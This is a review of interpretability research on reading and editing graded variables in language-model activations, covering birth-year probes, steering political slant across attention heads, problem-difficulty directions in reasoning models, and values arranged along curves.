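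The variances explain why the least-squares interchanges do nothing. Two randomly chosen people typically differ by about 0.2 along the least-squares direction and by about 4.1 along the DAS direction. Since the two directions are almost perpendicular, swapping the least-squares coordinate moves the activation only about 0.02 along the DAS direction, or 0.5% of the typical difference there. For the ridge direction, the same calculation gives 61%.

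Emneby and colleagues also found that, in the toy model, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the sum of the least-squares probe's squared weights. A variance that small may be just rounding error. In Llama, the probe's weight was spread over a long tail of components, and swapping their coordinates one at a time hardly changed the output.

Components that do nothing individually could still matter in combination. To test this, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search all combinations of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama, and of the top seven in the toy model. DAS found no direction that moved the output. This is a strong negative result because DAS is good at finding effective directions when they exist. But the 100 Llama components hold only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search left most of the tail untested.

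The ridge result is more informative than the success of DAS because DAS was trained on the same measure that the table reports. Each ridge probe was fit only to the labels, and the interventions were used only to choose among a dozen probes. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the 26-degree angle between the ridge and DAS directions is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In Llama, this angle fell as λ grew, reached its minimum at the λ that gave the best interventions, and then rose.

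### How much control the edits give

The ridge edits removed about 99% of the intervention loss in the toy model but only about half in Llama, and even that overstates the control. Because the loss squares the errors, moving every answer just 28% of the way to the source's decade would cut the loss from 13.7 to 7.1. The equivalent figure for DAS is 32%. Editing one direction at one token therefore gives only partial control over the birth year, perhaps because other directions, tokens or layers also carry it.

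An edit that made the model give the average decade for everyone would also roughly halve the loss, if the unedited answers vary about as much as the true decades. Emneby and colleagues also plot each answer's actual change against its intended change, but a general pull towards the middle would give an upward slope there too. An experimenter could rule this out by keeping the base person fixed and varying only the source. If the edit installs the source's birth year, the answer should rise and fall with that year. Some of the effect is probably real, because the ridge coordinate tracks the year well and the interchange inserts the source's value.

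### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

In Llama, testing on held-out data does reveal the bad probe. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes on 80% of the people and tested them on the rest. The least-squares loss rose from 0.05 on the fitting data to 0.38 on the test data, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Simple theory predicts an increase of about this size for least squares, since a regression with 4,096 weights and 6,400 people should have almost eight times as much error on new data as on the data used to fit it. The problem in Llama therefore looks like ordinary overfitting.

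Emneby and colleagues also checked this by finding the principal components on half of the prompts and measuring their covariance with birth year on the other half. The covariance was more than three standard errors from zero for 120 of the 4,096 components, compared with about 11 expected by chance. So roughly a hundred components are clearly related to birth year, and least squares also puts weight on thousands that may not be.

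In the toy model, a researcher who chose λ by held-out accuracy would have picked a probe whose edits do nothing. On sequences left out of the fitting, the least-squares probe had a loss of 0.0004, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.005, yet editing with it had no effect. Its quiet components must carry information about the belief, since their relation to it holds on new sequences, but the rest of the network does not respond to them. Emneby and colleagues leave open where this information comes from.

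They recommend choosing λ by the intervention loss instead. The case for this is weaker for language models than for the toy model. Checking held-out accuracy would already have ruled out least squares in Llama, and they do not report how well edits work with the λ that predicts best on new people. That λ may have worked almost as well as the one chosen by intervention loss.

Their method also requires causal data to choose the probe, so a researcher has to run interventions and know what the correct outputs would be. Because the intervention loss was used to choose the probe, it is no longer an independent test of that probe. The bias from choosing among a dozen candidates is probably small, but DAS fitted thousands of numbers to the outcomes, and both losses come from the full dataset. Testing the chosen probe and the DAS direction on people left out of the fitting would give a fairer estimate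 of each.

The birth-year results come from one language model and one variable. Sadeghi and Becker tested three models, but only on concepts with two classes. Their series of directions has the same form as the ridge formula, with the difference between the class means in place of the covariance. Across ten depths in each model, the best penalty for steering was at least as heavy as the best one for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. That agrees with the birth-year result that a good edit may need a heavier penalty than accurate prediction does.

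### Moving along the weights or along the covariance

An interchange uses a single vector v both to read the coordinates and to move the activation. The toy-model edits also move the activation within the plane of the probe's weights. The edit that Zhou and colleagues use, in its least-squares form with all the retained components, reads with the weights but moves the activation along its covariance with the label.

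This difference keeps their edit from failing the way the least-squares edit does. Multiplying each weight by the variance of its component gives the covariance. In the earlier example, the least-squares weights of 0.25 and 1.12 become 1 and 0.00011, so the irrelevant component almost disappears from the edit. They also use only the top fifty components, which excludes those with the least variance. The ineffective least-squares edits in Llama are therefore evidence against moving along the weights, but not against using least squares to decide how far to move along the covariance.

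As λ grows, the ridge regression direction approaches the covariance direction, and in Llama very large penalties made the interchanges worse. This doesn't necessarily count against the covariance edit, because an interchange can fail when the coordinate along v doesn't measure birth year well, even if moving along v would have the right effect. With a very large penalty, that coordinate depends heavily on high-variance components that have little to do with birth years, so the difference between two people's coordinates is a poor guide to the difference between their birth years. The covariance edit avoids this problem by using the regression to estimate birth year.

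Sadeghi and Becker show that a vector can predict a concept poorly and still steer well. When they scored examples with the difference of means, a random example with the concept scored higher than one without it 60–89% of the time, compared with 96–98% for the best probe. Yet for truthfulness, no direction they tried steered clearly better than the difference of means. They steer by adding a vector of fixed strength, which doesn't require using the vector to measure the concept.

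In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) use separate regressions to read a graded variable and to edit it. They gave six open language models long sequences from Mess3 and three other families of processes. They used least-squares probes to read the beliefs from the models' activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For the edits, they fitted a second regression that predicts the activation from the belief, with coefficients that come from the covariance between activations and beliefs. They then added the difference between the activations that this regression predicts for the target belief and for the current one.

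These edits moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the target belief. They worked best in the last third of the layers, where the edited predictions were sometimes as accurate for the new belief as the unedited ones had been for the original. Inserting a random belief did not bring the predictions closer to the target. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may have worked by changing only the probabilities of the next symbol, since a belief determines those probabilities. Even so, directions based on the covariance can set a graded variable in full-sized language models, even when the probes used to find the variable are unregularised.

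## Political slant: a graded trait spread over many attention heads

The edits described so far changed the residual stream, usually at one layer or a few neighbouring ones. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) edited up to 96 attention heads at once, at every token the model wrote. Their variable was political slant, from liberal to conservative in the American sense. They wanted to shift the views expressed in a whole essay, a much less specific target than a digit or a choice between two sentences.

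### Scores from votes

Their labels are DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists estimate from recorded votes in Congress. The method represents each lawmaker as a point in a space and each vote as two points, one for passing the bill and one for rejecting it. It assumes that lawmakers vote for the outcome nearer to them, with some randomness. An algorithm adjusts the points to fit the actual votes as closely as possible. As Nourji (2026) explains in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, lawmakers who often vote together end up close to each other, and those who rarely agree end up far apart.

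Kim and colleagues used the first of the method's two dimensions, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). A score summarises votes on many issues, so it cannot give a lawmaker's position on any one issue, a limitation that *L(u)PIN* (2024) also points out.

### A probe for every head

The dataset covers the 552 people with scores in the Congress of 2019–2021, including the president. Kim and colleagues asked the model for a statement by each politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the output of every attention head at this point, after the name but before the model had generated an opinion. They then fitted a separate ridge regression to each head's output using half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, and repeated the process with the halves swapped.

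They did this in three seven-billion-parameter models: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b (a fine-tuned Llama-2). Each model has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there were 1,024 probes per model. The table gives Spearman correlations between predicted and true scores.

| Probe | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best single head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
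| Average of the best 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Average of the best 512 heads | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Best single head, shuffled labels | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, same 32 heads | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

Averaging predictions from half of all the heads works about as well as using the best single head, so many heads must contain information about slant. Much of this information is probably redundant, because every head reads from the same residual stream. Non-linear probes were barely more accurate than linear ones, and the control with shuffled labels shows that chance patterns cannot explain the fit.

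Kim and colleagues also cubed the scores, which keeps their order but changes their spacing. The rank correlations barely changed, but R² fell from 0.82–0.83 to 0.60–0.63, so the activations fit the original spacing better than the cubed one.

The researchers also applied the lawmaker probes, without refitting them, to the model's activations as it wrote a statement from each of 400 American news outlets. The true values came from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst rate articles. The strong correlations between the probes' predictions and these values show that the probes did more than memorise lawmakers' scores.

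### How much of the fit is party membership?

Democrats and Republicans hardly overlap on the DW-NOMINATE scale, so a probe could do well by detecting only the party. A probe that separates two equal groups perfectly but orders each group at random gets an average Spearman correlation of 0.75, as with the two constructions in the verb-bias experiments. If the actual probes separate the parties perfectly, the best single heads' scores of about 0.85 correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.4 within each party, and the 32-head averages correspond to about 0.5. Party would then account for most of the fit, but the probes would also partly capture who is more moderate within each party.

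The best heads' R² is less encouraging, because it is lower than the R² from guessing each lawmaker's party average. In recent Congresses, Democrats have averaged about −0.4 and Republicans about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 within each party, so that guess would give an R² of about 0.90.

Party may also explain the result of another check, in which Kim and colleagues replaced each score y with sin(10y), a wave that rises and falls about three times between −1 and 1. A linear probe for ideology should do badly on this wave, yet the best heads still reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.56. The wave is high at −0.4 and low at 0.5, so a probe that detects party would predict part of it.

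Kim and colleagues do not report the correlation within each party, although they could calculate it from the predictions they already have. In a relevant control, Nourji asked models to reverse the letters of each politician's name. The task is unrelated to politics, but the best heads still predicted the scores with correlations of 0.77 in Llama-2, 0.68 in Llama-3.1 and 0.69 in Qwen-2.5, about what party alone would give. In the same models, the political prompt raised the correlations to between 0.83 and 0.88.

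The only direct comparison within parties uses a model's answers instead of its activations. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), Wu and colleagues compared ideology scores derived from ChatGPT's answers about senators with DW-NOMINATE's second dimension, which some researchers now interpret as a split between supporters and opponents of the establishment. The correlation was 0.58 among Democrats and 0.03 among Republicans. This is little evidence about the first dimension, but it suggests that a model's knowledge of differences within a party can be uneven.

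The labels may overstate how well a single scale describes politicians' views. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, who showed that when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension fits lawmakers' votes well even if they disagree on several separate issues.

### Parties and parliaments outside the United States

Testing the probes on other countries is a partial check, because a probe that detects only Democrats and Republicans should fail there. Kim and colleagues applied the American probes to 411 parties from around the world and compared the predictions with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, a political science database. The overall correlation in Llama-2 was 0.53. It was between 0.84 and 0.92 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but negative in some countries. Each country has only a few parties, so the national figures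 are imprecise. The model might also place a foreign party by comparing it with the Democrats or the Republicans, which would work best for countries that English-language writers often compare with the United States.

Nourji fitted new probes to 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using NOMINATE scores that other researchers had calculated from their votes. The best heads reached correlations of 0.42 in Llama-2, 0.67 in Llama-3.1 and 0.46 in Qwen-2.5. For American lawmakers from the same years, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data cannot explain the gap. Nourji suggests that the models have seen less English text about European politicians, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one. The American task may also be easier because knowing which of two parties a person belongs to is enough for a correlation of about 0.75, whereas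 the European members belonged to several political groups.

The heads that predicted American scores best also tended to predict European scores best. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either set and the results of the name-reversal task. This suggests that the same parts of the model carry political information about both places. The directions could still differ, because a head's output has 128 numbers and two probes could read it along perpendicular directions. Nourji did not apply the American probes to European politicians or edit any activations.

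### Pushing many heads at once

To steer a model, Kim and colleagues chose the K heads with the best probes and changed the output x of each one to

x + ασθ

Here θ holds that head's ridge coefficients, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α is a strength set by the experimenter. A positive α should make the text more conservative and a negative α more liberal. Multiplying by σ gives a larger push to heads whose outputs vary more. The edit moves activations along the probe's weights, and the ridge penalty was chosen for how well the probe predicts, so the edit runs the same risk that the birth-year experiments exposed.

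The researchers asked each model to write about nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. They used seven strengths from −30 to 30 and six values of K from 16 to 96, which produced 1,134 essays, one for each combination of model, issue, strength and K. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, rated the slant of each essay on a seven-point scale. To check these ratings, ten people of mixed politics rated 21 of the Llama-2 essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (an intraclass correlation of 0.91).

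With at least 64 heads edited, the correlation between α and the rating was 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. These figures pool all nine issues. If the essays' starting slant differed by issue, the correlations would be well below 1 even with an edit that worked equally well on every issue. The edits were most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on free speech and trust in science. Editing more heads had a larger effect.

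Some steered essays contradicted themselves. At α = 20, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. As a side effect, steering towards the liberal side made essays on gun control and climate change much longer.

Kim and colleagues also tested two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ended, giving the model a list of facts about each. The correlations were 0.48 for a law promoting nuclear energy and 0.47 for a strike by car workers. The essays supported the nuclear law at both −20 and 20, but the liberal version emphasized climate change and poor communities, while the conservative one emphasized independence from Russian and Chinese fuel. An edit that only inserted stock opinions on familiar issues would be unlikely to produce this difference.

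The effect of editing heads depends strongly on which layers they are in. In Llama-2, edits to the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.54, but edits to the last 11 gave −0.02, even though one of the model's ten best probes is in layer 26. Slant therefore seems to be decodable in the later layers but to have no causal effect there. If fewer heads were edited in the later layers, that could explain part of the difference.

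For each of the three models, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the essays coherent when the strength exceeded 30 in either direction. At −50, Mistral kept repeating "or are not able to work".

### Strength and target value

A strength of 20 is a setting on a dial, whereas a DW-NOMINATE score of 0.2 is a target value. Kim and colleagues' edit adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the probe reads there. By their formula, the reading changes by ασ‖θ‖², which differs from head to head. To bring one head's reading from ŷ to a target y*, the strength would have to be

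α = (y* − ŷ) / (σ‖θ‖²)

Suppose the target is −0.4 and two heads each have σ = 0.5. The first has ‖θ‖² = 0.01 and a reading of 0.1, so it needs a strength of −100. The second has ‖θ‖² = 0.04 and a reading of −0.3, so it needs a strength of −5. A shared strength of −20 would move the first head's reading only to 0 and the second's past the target to −0.7.

An experimenter setting a score of −0.4 would therefore have to take a new reading for each head at each token. They would also have to edit layer by layer, because changing an early head changes the input to later ones. The readings may be unreliable in essays, because Kim and colleagues fitted the probes at the end of a prompt about a named lawmaker. When Mistral wrote ordinary essays without edits, the readings had a standard deviation of 0.65 from token to token, which is large for a scale from −1 to 1.

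Even if every probe predicted −0.4, someone would still have to check whether the essay's slant matched that score, and seven-point essay ratings don't convert directly to DW-NOMINATE scores. One solution would be to have the unedited model write essays in the names of lawmakers with known scores, then rate those essays on the same seven-point scale. If essays for lawmakers near −0.4 typically get a 3, an edit to −0.4 should also produce essays rated 3. Repeating this for moderate and extreme targets within one party would show whether the edit controls degrees of ideology or only party.

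The existing results cannot settle this. Average ratings rose steadily with α, most clearly in Llama-2, but the average could also rise if more essays switched sides and few became moderate. Two-class labels are also enough for this kind of steering. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) computed the difference between the average activations for liberal and conservative texts and added it to 256 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. This shifted the model's answers on the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, in the intended direction for all 11 phrasings of the prompt.

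Gurgurov and colleagues rescaled each direction to length one and multiplied it by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so the strength of 25 they used moves every head by 25 standard deviations, which no ordinary text would do. The answers stayed usable in English, and the directions also worked in four other languages, but in Turkish, steering towards the liberal side raised the average number of useless answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62.

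Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, describes a similar direction taken from a probe trained only to tell tweets by Republican politicians from those by Democrats. Amplifying the direction made text more partisan, but sometimes with the opposite slant from the one intended.

### Judging bias, voting and images

If the direction represents ideology in general, it should also affect tasks other than writing opinions. Zhang (2025) tested this in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, using Kim and colleagues' method on Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. In the first test, the models judged whether each of 240 political statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 called most of the statements conservative when steered left and most of them liberal when steered right. Zhang compares this to a person who judges bias from their own position. A simpler possibility is that conservative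 writers often use "liberal" as a criticism, so steering towards conservative text makes that word more likely.

Zhang measured the effect by correlating α with the average judgement for five numbers of edited heads. In Llama-2, all five correlations were between −0.72 and −0.99. The numerical coding Zhang gives would make these positive, so the direction of the effect depends on the description of the labels. In Llama-3.1, three of the five were between 0.83 and 0.94, meaning that steering to the left made the model call more statements liberal. The other two were 0.43 and −0.55, which could be noise because each correlation was computed from only seven averages. The same method can therefore produce opposite effects in two models from the same family.

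Simulated votes were harder to change. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Zhang limited the steering strength to 20 because 30 often produced incoherent text. As liberals, all three models chose Biden almost regardless of the edit. As a conservative, Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when Zhang steered it to the right. Llama-3.1's votes shifted weakly in the expected direction, and Qwen-2.5's hardly changed.

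Zhang's master's thesis (2026), also called *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, suggests that the instruction to answer as a liberal or conservative may already determine the relevant activations, leaving little for the edit to change. Training the models to be agreeable may also favour Biden. Another explanation is that a choice of candidate depends on more than one political dimension. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, found that a single political axis mixes several concepts, and trained vectors for separate dimensions in eight models.

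The thesis also covers Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. Zhang fitted probes to text about lawmakers and applied them to 550 official portraits. The average reading for a portrait correlated at 0.54 with the person's DW-NOMINATE score. For photographs and graphics that members of Congress posted on Twitter, the correlation with the member's score was 0.58. The model may simply recognise the faces in the portraits, and party alone could produce correlations of this size.

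Zhang acknowledges that probes fitted to politicians' names cannot separate ideology from party or from recognising the politician. Zhang proposes fitting a probe to party manifestos or statements of opinion instead, then checking whether it still predicts politicians' parties from their names, speeches or portraits.

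## Problem difficulty: one steering success and one failure

How difficult a problem is depends on who is trying to solve it, so researchers who look for difficulty in a model's activations must choose between difficulty for people and difficulty for language models. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) steered along a direction for human-rated difficulty and reported that pushing a model towards "easier" made it more accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) took their difficulty labels from models' results instead, and found that steering along their direction had no more effect than steering along a random one.

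### Difficulty for whom?

Both studies use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each solver has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Fitting this formula to the results of many solvers, whether students or language models, puts all the problems on one scale.

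Lugoloobi and Russell used problems with difficulty scores from Easy2Hard-Bench. The scores for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are based on students' results, and those for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, are based on language models' results. In each of 60 models, they fitted linear probes to 500 problems of each kind, using activations at the tokens that follow the problem in the prompt. The best Spearman correlation was 0.88 for AMC and 0.58 for GSM8K, and every model's best AMC probe reached at least 0.82.

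This comparison changes the problems along with the labels. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided this by labelling the same AMC problems with both the human ratings and the share of attempts that the model got right. The correlations were 0.83–0.87 for human ratings and 0.40–0.64 for the model's own success, so human ratings are easier to decode even when the problems are the same.

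Vocabulary may explain much of the difference. A baseline that used only weighted word counts reached 0.72–0.74 when predicting human ratings but at most 0.47 when predicting the models' success. Some topics are harder for students than others, and the words of a problem reveal its topic. Editing along a direction for human-rated difficulty could therefore also change the model's representation of the topic.

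In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three reasoning settings, the correlation for the model's own success fell from 0.58 at the lowest setting to 0.40 at the highest. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes success harder to read from the activations. But the word-count baseline, which doesn't use the activations, also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so part of the drop probably comes from the labels. The model made only five attempts at each problem. If it gets nearly everything right, many problems have the same score and no probe can rank them.

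Probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than human ratings did. But GPT-OSS-20B wrote more reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so human ratings may be the better label for an experiment on reasoning length.

Lugoloobi and Russell also prefer human ratings because of how their probes changed during reinforcement learning. The training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, from 64.7% to 76.2% on the MATH500 test. Over the same training, the AMC probes stayed stable or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their accuracy in some layers. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run and again compares different problems.

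### Steering towards "easier"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered the same Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model, before its reinforcement learning. They used the AMC probe's coefficients as the steering vector, with strengths from −3 (easier) to 3 (harder), and tested the model on MATH500. Negative strengths raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, especially at −3. Positive strengths lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except at a strength of 1, which raised it on hard ones. They plot these results without giving the numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They do not state which layer they edited or report a comparison with random directions.

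In their main example of what they call hallucination, the unedited model answered a question about sums of powers by repeating one word until it reached the length limit. It did the same when steered at a strength of 3. At −3, it wrote a short solution with Python code and gave the correct answer, 64. On most questions, steering at −3 shortened the answers and added code.

The edit may therefore have worked by preventing repetition or bringing out code, rather than by changing how difficult the model represents the problem to be. The positive strengths are a partial control. They are edits of the same size in the opposite direction, and they mostly did harm, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have helped. But other directions might also shorten answers or produce more code, and Lugoloobi and Russell did not test any.

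### Four tests of a difficulty direction

Gjølbye and colleagues studied how a reasoning model's activations move while it works on a problem. A reasoning model is trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. At a given layer, the activations of successive tokens form a path. The researchers defined the path's directness as the straight-line distance between its ends divided by its length. Long paths are almost automatically less direct, so they subtracted the directness predicted from the length of the reasoning.

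After this correction, harder problems had more direct paths. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model used for the causal tests, the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness at a middle layer was 0.48 for programming problems and 0.17 for mathematics. The tests check whether the direction a probe uses to read difficulty causes this relationship.

The labels came from a Rasch model fitted to the results of 32 language models, and they correlated only moderately with existing difficulty ratings (0.55 for programming and 0.42 for mathematics). Gjølbye and colleagues removed the part of both the activations and the labels that length could predict, then fitted ridge probes at ten points along the reasoning and at five layers. They kept the direction that predicted best, which had a cross-validated R² of about 0.22 for programming and 0.30 for mathematics.

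Three of the four tests reanalyse recorded activations:

- **Deleting the direction.** Removing it from every recorded activation changed the correlation between difficulty and directness by at most 0.02% of its value. Deleting random directions had similarly small effects.
- **Erasing difficulty.** Repeated deletion with INLP took three rounds for programming and six for mathematics to bring the probe's R² below 0.02. The correlations went from 0.4829 to 0.4828 and from 0.1734 to 0.1737.
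- **Mediation.** This analysis estimated how much of the relationship runs through the difficulty that a probe reads at the end of the prompt. It compared the variation explained by the probe's reading with that explained by the true label. The ratio was 0.17 for programming, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 3.16, and 5.05 for mathematics, with an interval from 0.75 to 371.

The mediation estimates are too imprecise to support any conclusion. The two deletion tests are precise, but they would probably have given the same result even if the model did use the direction. Directness depends on distances in 3,584 dimensions, and an average direction accounts for about 0.03% of a squared distance, so removing up to six directions can hardly change the path's shape. Removing them also cannot show what the model would have done without them, because the model had already finished its answer.

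Only the fourth test intervened in the running model. At each token of the reasoning on programming problems, Gjølbye and colleagues added

α · σ · v

where v is the probe's direction, σ is the standard deviation of the coordinates along it, and α took nine values from −3 to 3. They repeated this with a random direction and with one perpendicular to the probe's, using steps of the same size. The correlation between difficulty and directness ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 for the probe's direction, from 0.26 to 0.43 for the random one and from 0.32 to 0.49 for the perpendicular one. None of the three showed a trend. Average reasoning length stayed within 5% throughout, at 38,000 to 41,000 tokens. They conclude that the four tests together are inconsistent with a causal role for the direction.

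The steering test is weaker than it looks because chance differences between runs are about as large as any effect it could have found. At α = 0 steering adds nothing, so the three conditions should agree, but their correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32.

The correlation is also a poor measure of this kind of edit's effect. Suppose a higher difficulty reading causes a more direct path. Adding the same amount to every problem's reading would make all the paths more direct, but the hard problems would still have more direct paths than the easy ones, so the correlation would barely change even though the direction controlled directness. The average directness at each strength would have been more informative, but Gjølbye and colleagues report only the correlation and the length.

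Reasoning length is a better outcome to measure, but the paper removed length from the data before fitting the probe, so there was little reason to expect the probe's direction to affect it. The step may also have been too small. If the activations hardly vary along that direction, as with the least-squares direction for birth years, three standard deviations is a tiny change, and random edits of the same size would also do nothing. The paper does not report the standard deviation, σ.

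### A direction that changes reasoning length

Reasoning length in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B can be steered. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged the model's activations just before reasoning starts for each of the five difficulty levels in the MATH dataset. They subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the other four. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction (cosines around 0.99) and were larger for harder levels. To steer the model, the researchers added a multiple of the mean difference at every layer and every token.

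| Model and test | Result | Strength −0.2 (easier) | No edit | Strength 0.2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, science questions | Reasoning tokens | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 |
| | Accuracy | 5.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 7B, predicting a program's output | Reasoning tokens | 281 | 1,626 | 4,688 |
| | Accuracy | 61.9% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| 1.5B, predicting a program's output | Reasoning tokens | 1,972 | 4,682 | 10,482 |
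| | Accuracy | 26.3% | 8.7% | 0.8% |

In the 7B model, steering towards "easier" lowered accuracy, the opposite of what Lugoloobi and Russell report. Either result is compatible with a difficulty direction, because an edit changes only how the model approaches the problem, not how hard the problem is. The model may stop too soon if it treats a hard problem as easy, or never finish if it treats the problem as harder.

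The 1.5B model's results on predicting a program's output suggest why Lugoloobi and Russell saw an improvement. Sheng and colleagues explain that this model's overlong answers tend to drift from the instructions and are sometimes cut off, so shortening them helps. DeepSeek made this model by further training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model that Lugoloobi and Russell steered. Their gain may therefore be better evidence about how small models fail than about difficulty.

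Sheng and colleagues did not test random directions either. Their vector is a difference of averages, so it could mostly reflect how long the model is about to reason, which correlates with difficulty.

*Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) supports treating length and difficulty separately. It derives a direction for deliberation from contrasting prompts and removes the components for instruction-following and style from it. Steering against this direction shortened reasoning by up to 22% on mathematics and science questions, and accuracy changed by about 1% in most settings. The direction showed no sign of overlapping with the model's representation of task complexity.

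In the same work, a plot of the top principal components before reasoning begins shows tasks arranged from simple to complex along a U-shaped curve. If difficulty follows a curve like this, moving an activation in a straight line could take it away from the values that real problems produce, even if a linear probe ranks the problems well.

### Early and late signals

The choice of layer may matter as well. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated the AMC problems into 20 other languages and fitted a probe for each language at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes worked best on their own language at around layer 30 (average correlation 0.82) and on other languages at around layer 16 (0.78). Formulas and numbers, which translation leaves unchanged, could explain some of the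 success across languages, but ordinary vocabulary cannot.

Civelli and colleagues infer that models first form an estimate of difficulty shared across languages and later make it specific to each language, but the two signals are less distinct than this suggests. Using the best layer for transfer lowers the correlation on the probe's own language by only 0.014, whereas using the best layer for a single language lowers the correlation on other languages by 0.177. The later layers seem to lose the shared direction without adding much information about difficulty. The depth of the peaks also varies by model. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the single-language peak was around layer 14 and the transfer peak around layer 9, so both came before the middle.

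They did not edit any activations. But their results suggest that the earlier peak is a good place to try editing, because the direction there depends less on the wording and the model has many layers left to use that direction. Steering in one language with a direction found in another would test whether the model uses the shared signal.

### An experiment that could separate the readings

The two main studies differ in so many ways that neither result refutes the other.

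| | Lugoloobi and Russell | Gjølbye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Students' results | Results of 32 language models |
| Model steered | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Source of the direction | Tokens at the end of the prompt | Tokens during the reasoning, with length removed |
| Test problems | Mathematics | Programming |
| Outcomes | Accuracy, answer length, use of code | Correlation of difficulty with directness, reasoning length |
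| Control directions | None reported | Random and perpendicular |

Both also add a fixed amount to every problem's activations. An experimenter could instead apply Zhou and colleagues' method to the AMC problems in both models. In each model, they would fit one direction to the human ratings and another to the model's own success, using activations at the end of the prompt. They would then set every problem to the same difficulty, first low, then medium, then high. Edits of the same size along many random directions would serve as controls.

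If the model uses the direction to decide how long to reason, it should reason longer as the target rises, and for similar lengths on easy and hard problems. If the direction has no effect, the model should still reason longer on hard problems than on easy ones at every target, as it does without an edit. Comparing the two labels would show whether the choice of label explains the conflict.

The experimenter should also score accuracy separately on the problems where the unedited model finishes its answer. If steering towards "easier" helps only on the problems where the unedited model gets stuck repeating itself, Lugoloobi and Russell's improvement comes from stopping the repetition. If steering improved accuracy on the other problems by more than random directions do, and without extra code in the answers, that would be much better evidence that the model uses its estimate of difficulty.

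## Counts, dates and weekdays: values that lie along a curve

Almost all the edits described so far moved activations along a straight line. Such an edit can fail even when a linear probe predicts the variable well, because the activations for successive values may lie along a curve through several dimensions, as they seem to for task complexity. In the cases below, researchers mapped such a curve, and in most cases they also edited activations along it.

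### A scale bent into a half circle

Suppose a model stores a count from 0 to 100 on a half circle of radius 1. The count 0 sits at the left end (−1, 0), 50 at the top (0, 1) and 100 at the right end (1, 0), with the other counts evenly spaced between them. One number gives the position along the arc, so the variable is one-dimensional, but the arc takes up two dimensions.

A linear probe predicts the count very well here. The horizontal position rises steadily with the count. The height rises and then falls, so it is uncorrelated with the count and the probe gives it no weight. If all counts are equally common, the horizontal position alone gives an R² of 0.986.

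When we try to change 0 into 50, the shortest edit that makes the probe read 50 moves the activation horizontally to the centre, (0, 0), but the model's real activations for 50 are at (0, 1). The centre is the same distance from every count. Measuring the edit in units of natural variation doesn't help, because the height does not covary with the count, so the covariance edit is also horizontal. We can't detect the mistake with the probe, because it reads 50 at both the centre and the top.

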